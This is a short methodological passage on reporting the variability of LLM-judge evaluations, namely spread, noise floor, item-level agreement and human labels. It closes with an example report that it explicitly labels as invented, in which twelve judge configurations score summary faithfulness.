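Most reports need only a few of these measures. A report should give the spread along with the number of configurations, the lowest and highest results, and the noise floor. One item-level coefficient shows whether configurations that agree on the average still disagree about single items. Detecting errors that all the configurations share requires human labels. In the invented report below, the human average lies outside the range of the twelve configurations, which could not be seen from the spread alone.

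> Twelve configurations (four prompts on each of three judge models) scored the faithfulness of 300 summaries from 1 to 5. The evaluator chose the configurations before seeing any scores. Fourteen of the 3,600 replies were unreadable, so the results cover the 288 summaries with a complete set of scores. The average was 3.41 under the harshest configuration and 3.87 under the most lenient, a spread of 0.46 points. Identical configurations would produce a spread of about 0.10, based on repeated calls for 100 summaries. Krippendorff's alpha for single summaries was 0.60 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.65). Two people who had not seen the judges' scores graded 60 of the summaries, chosen at random, and gave an average of 3.2. The twelve configurations averaged 3.6 on the same summaries, and none averaged below 3.3.
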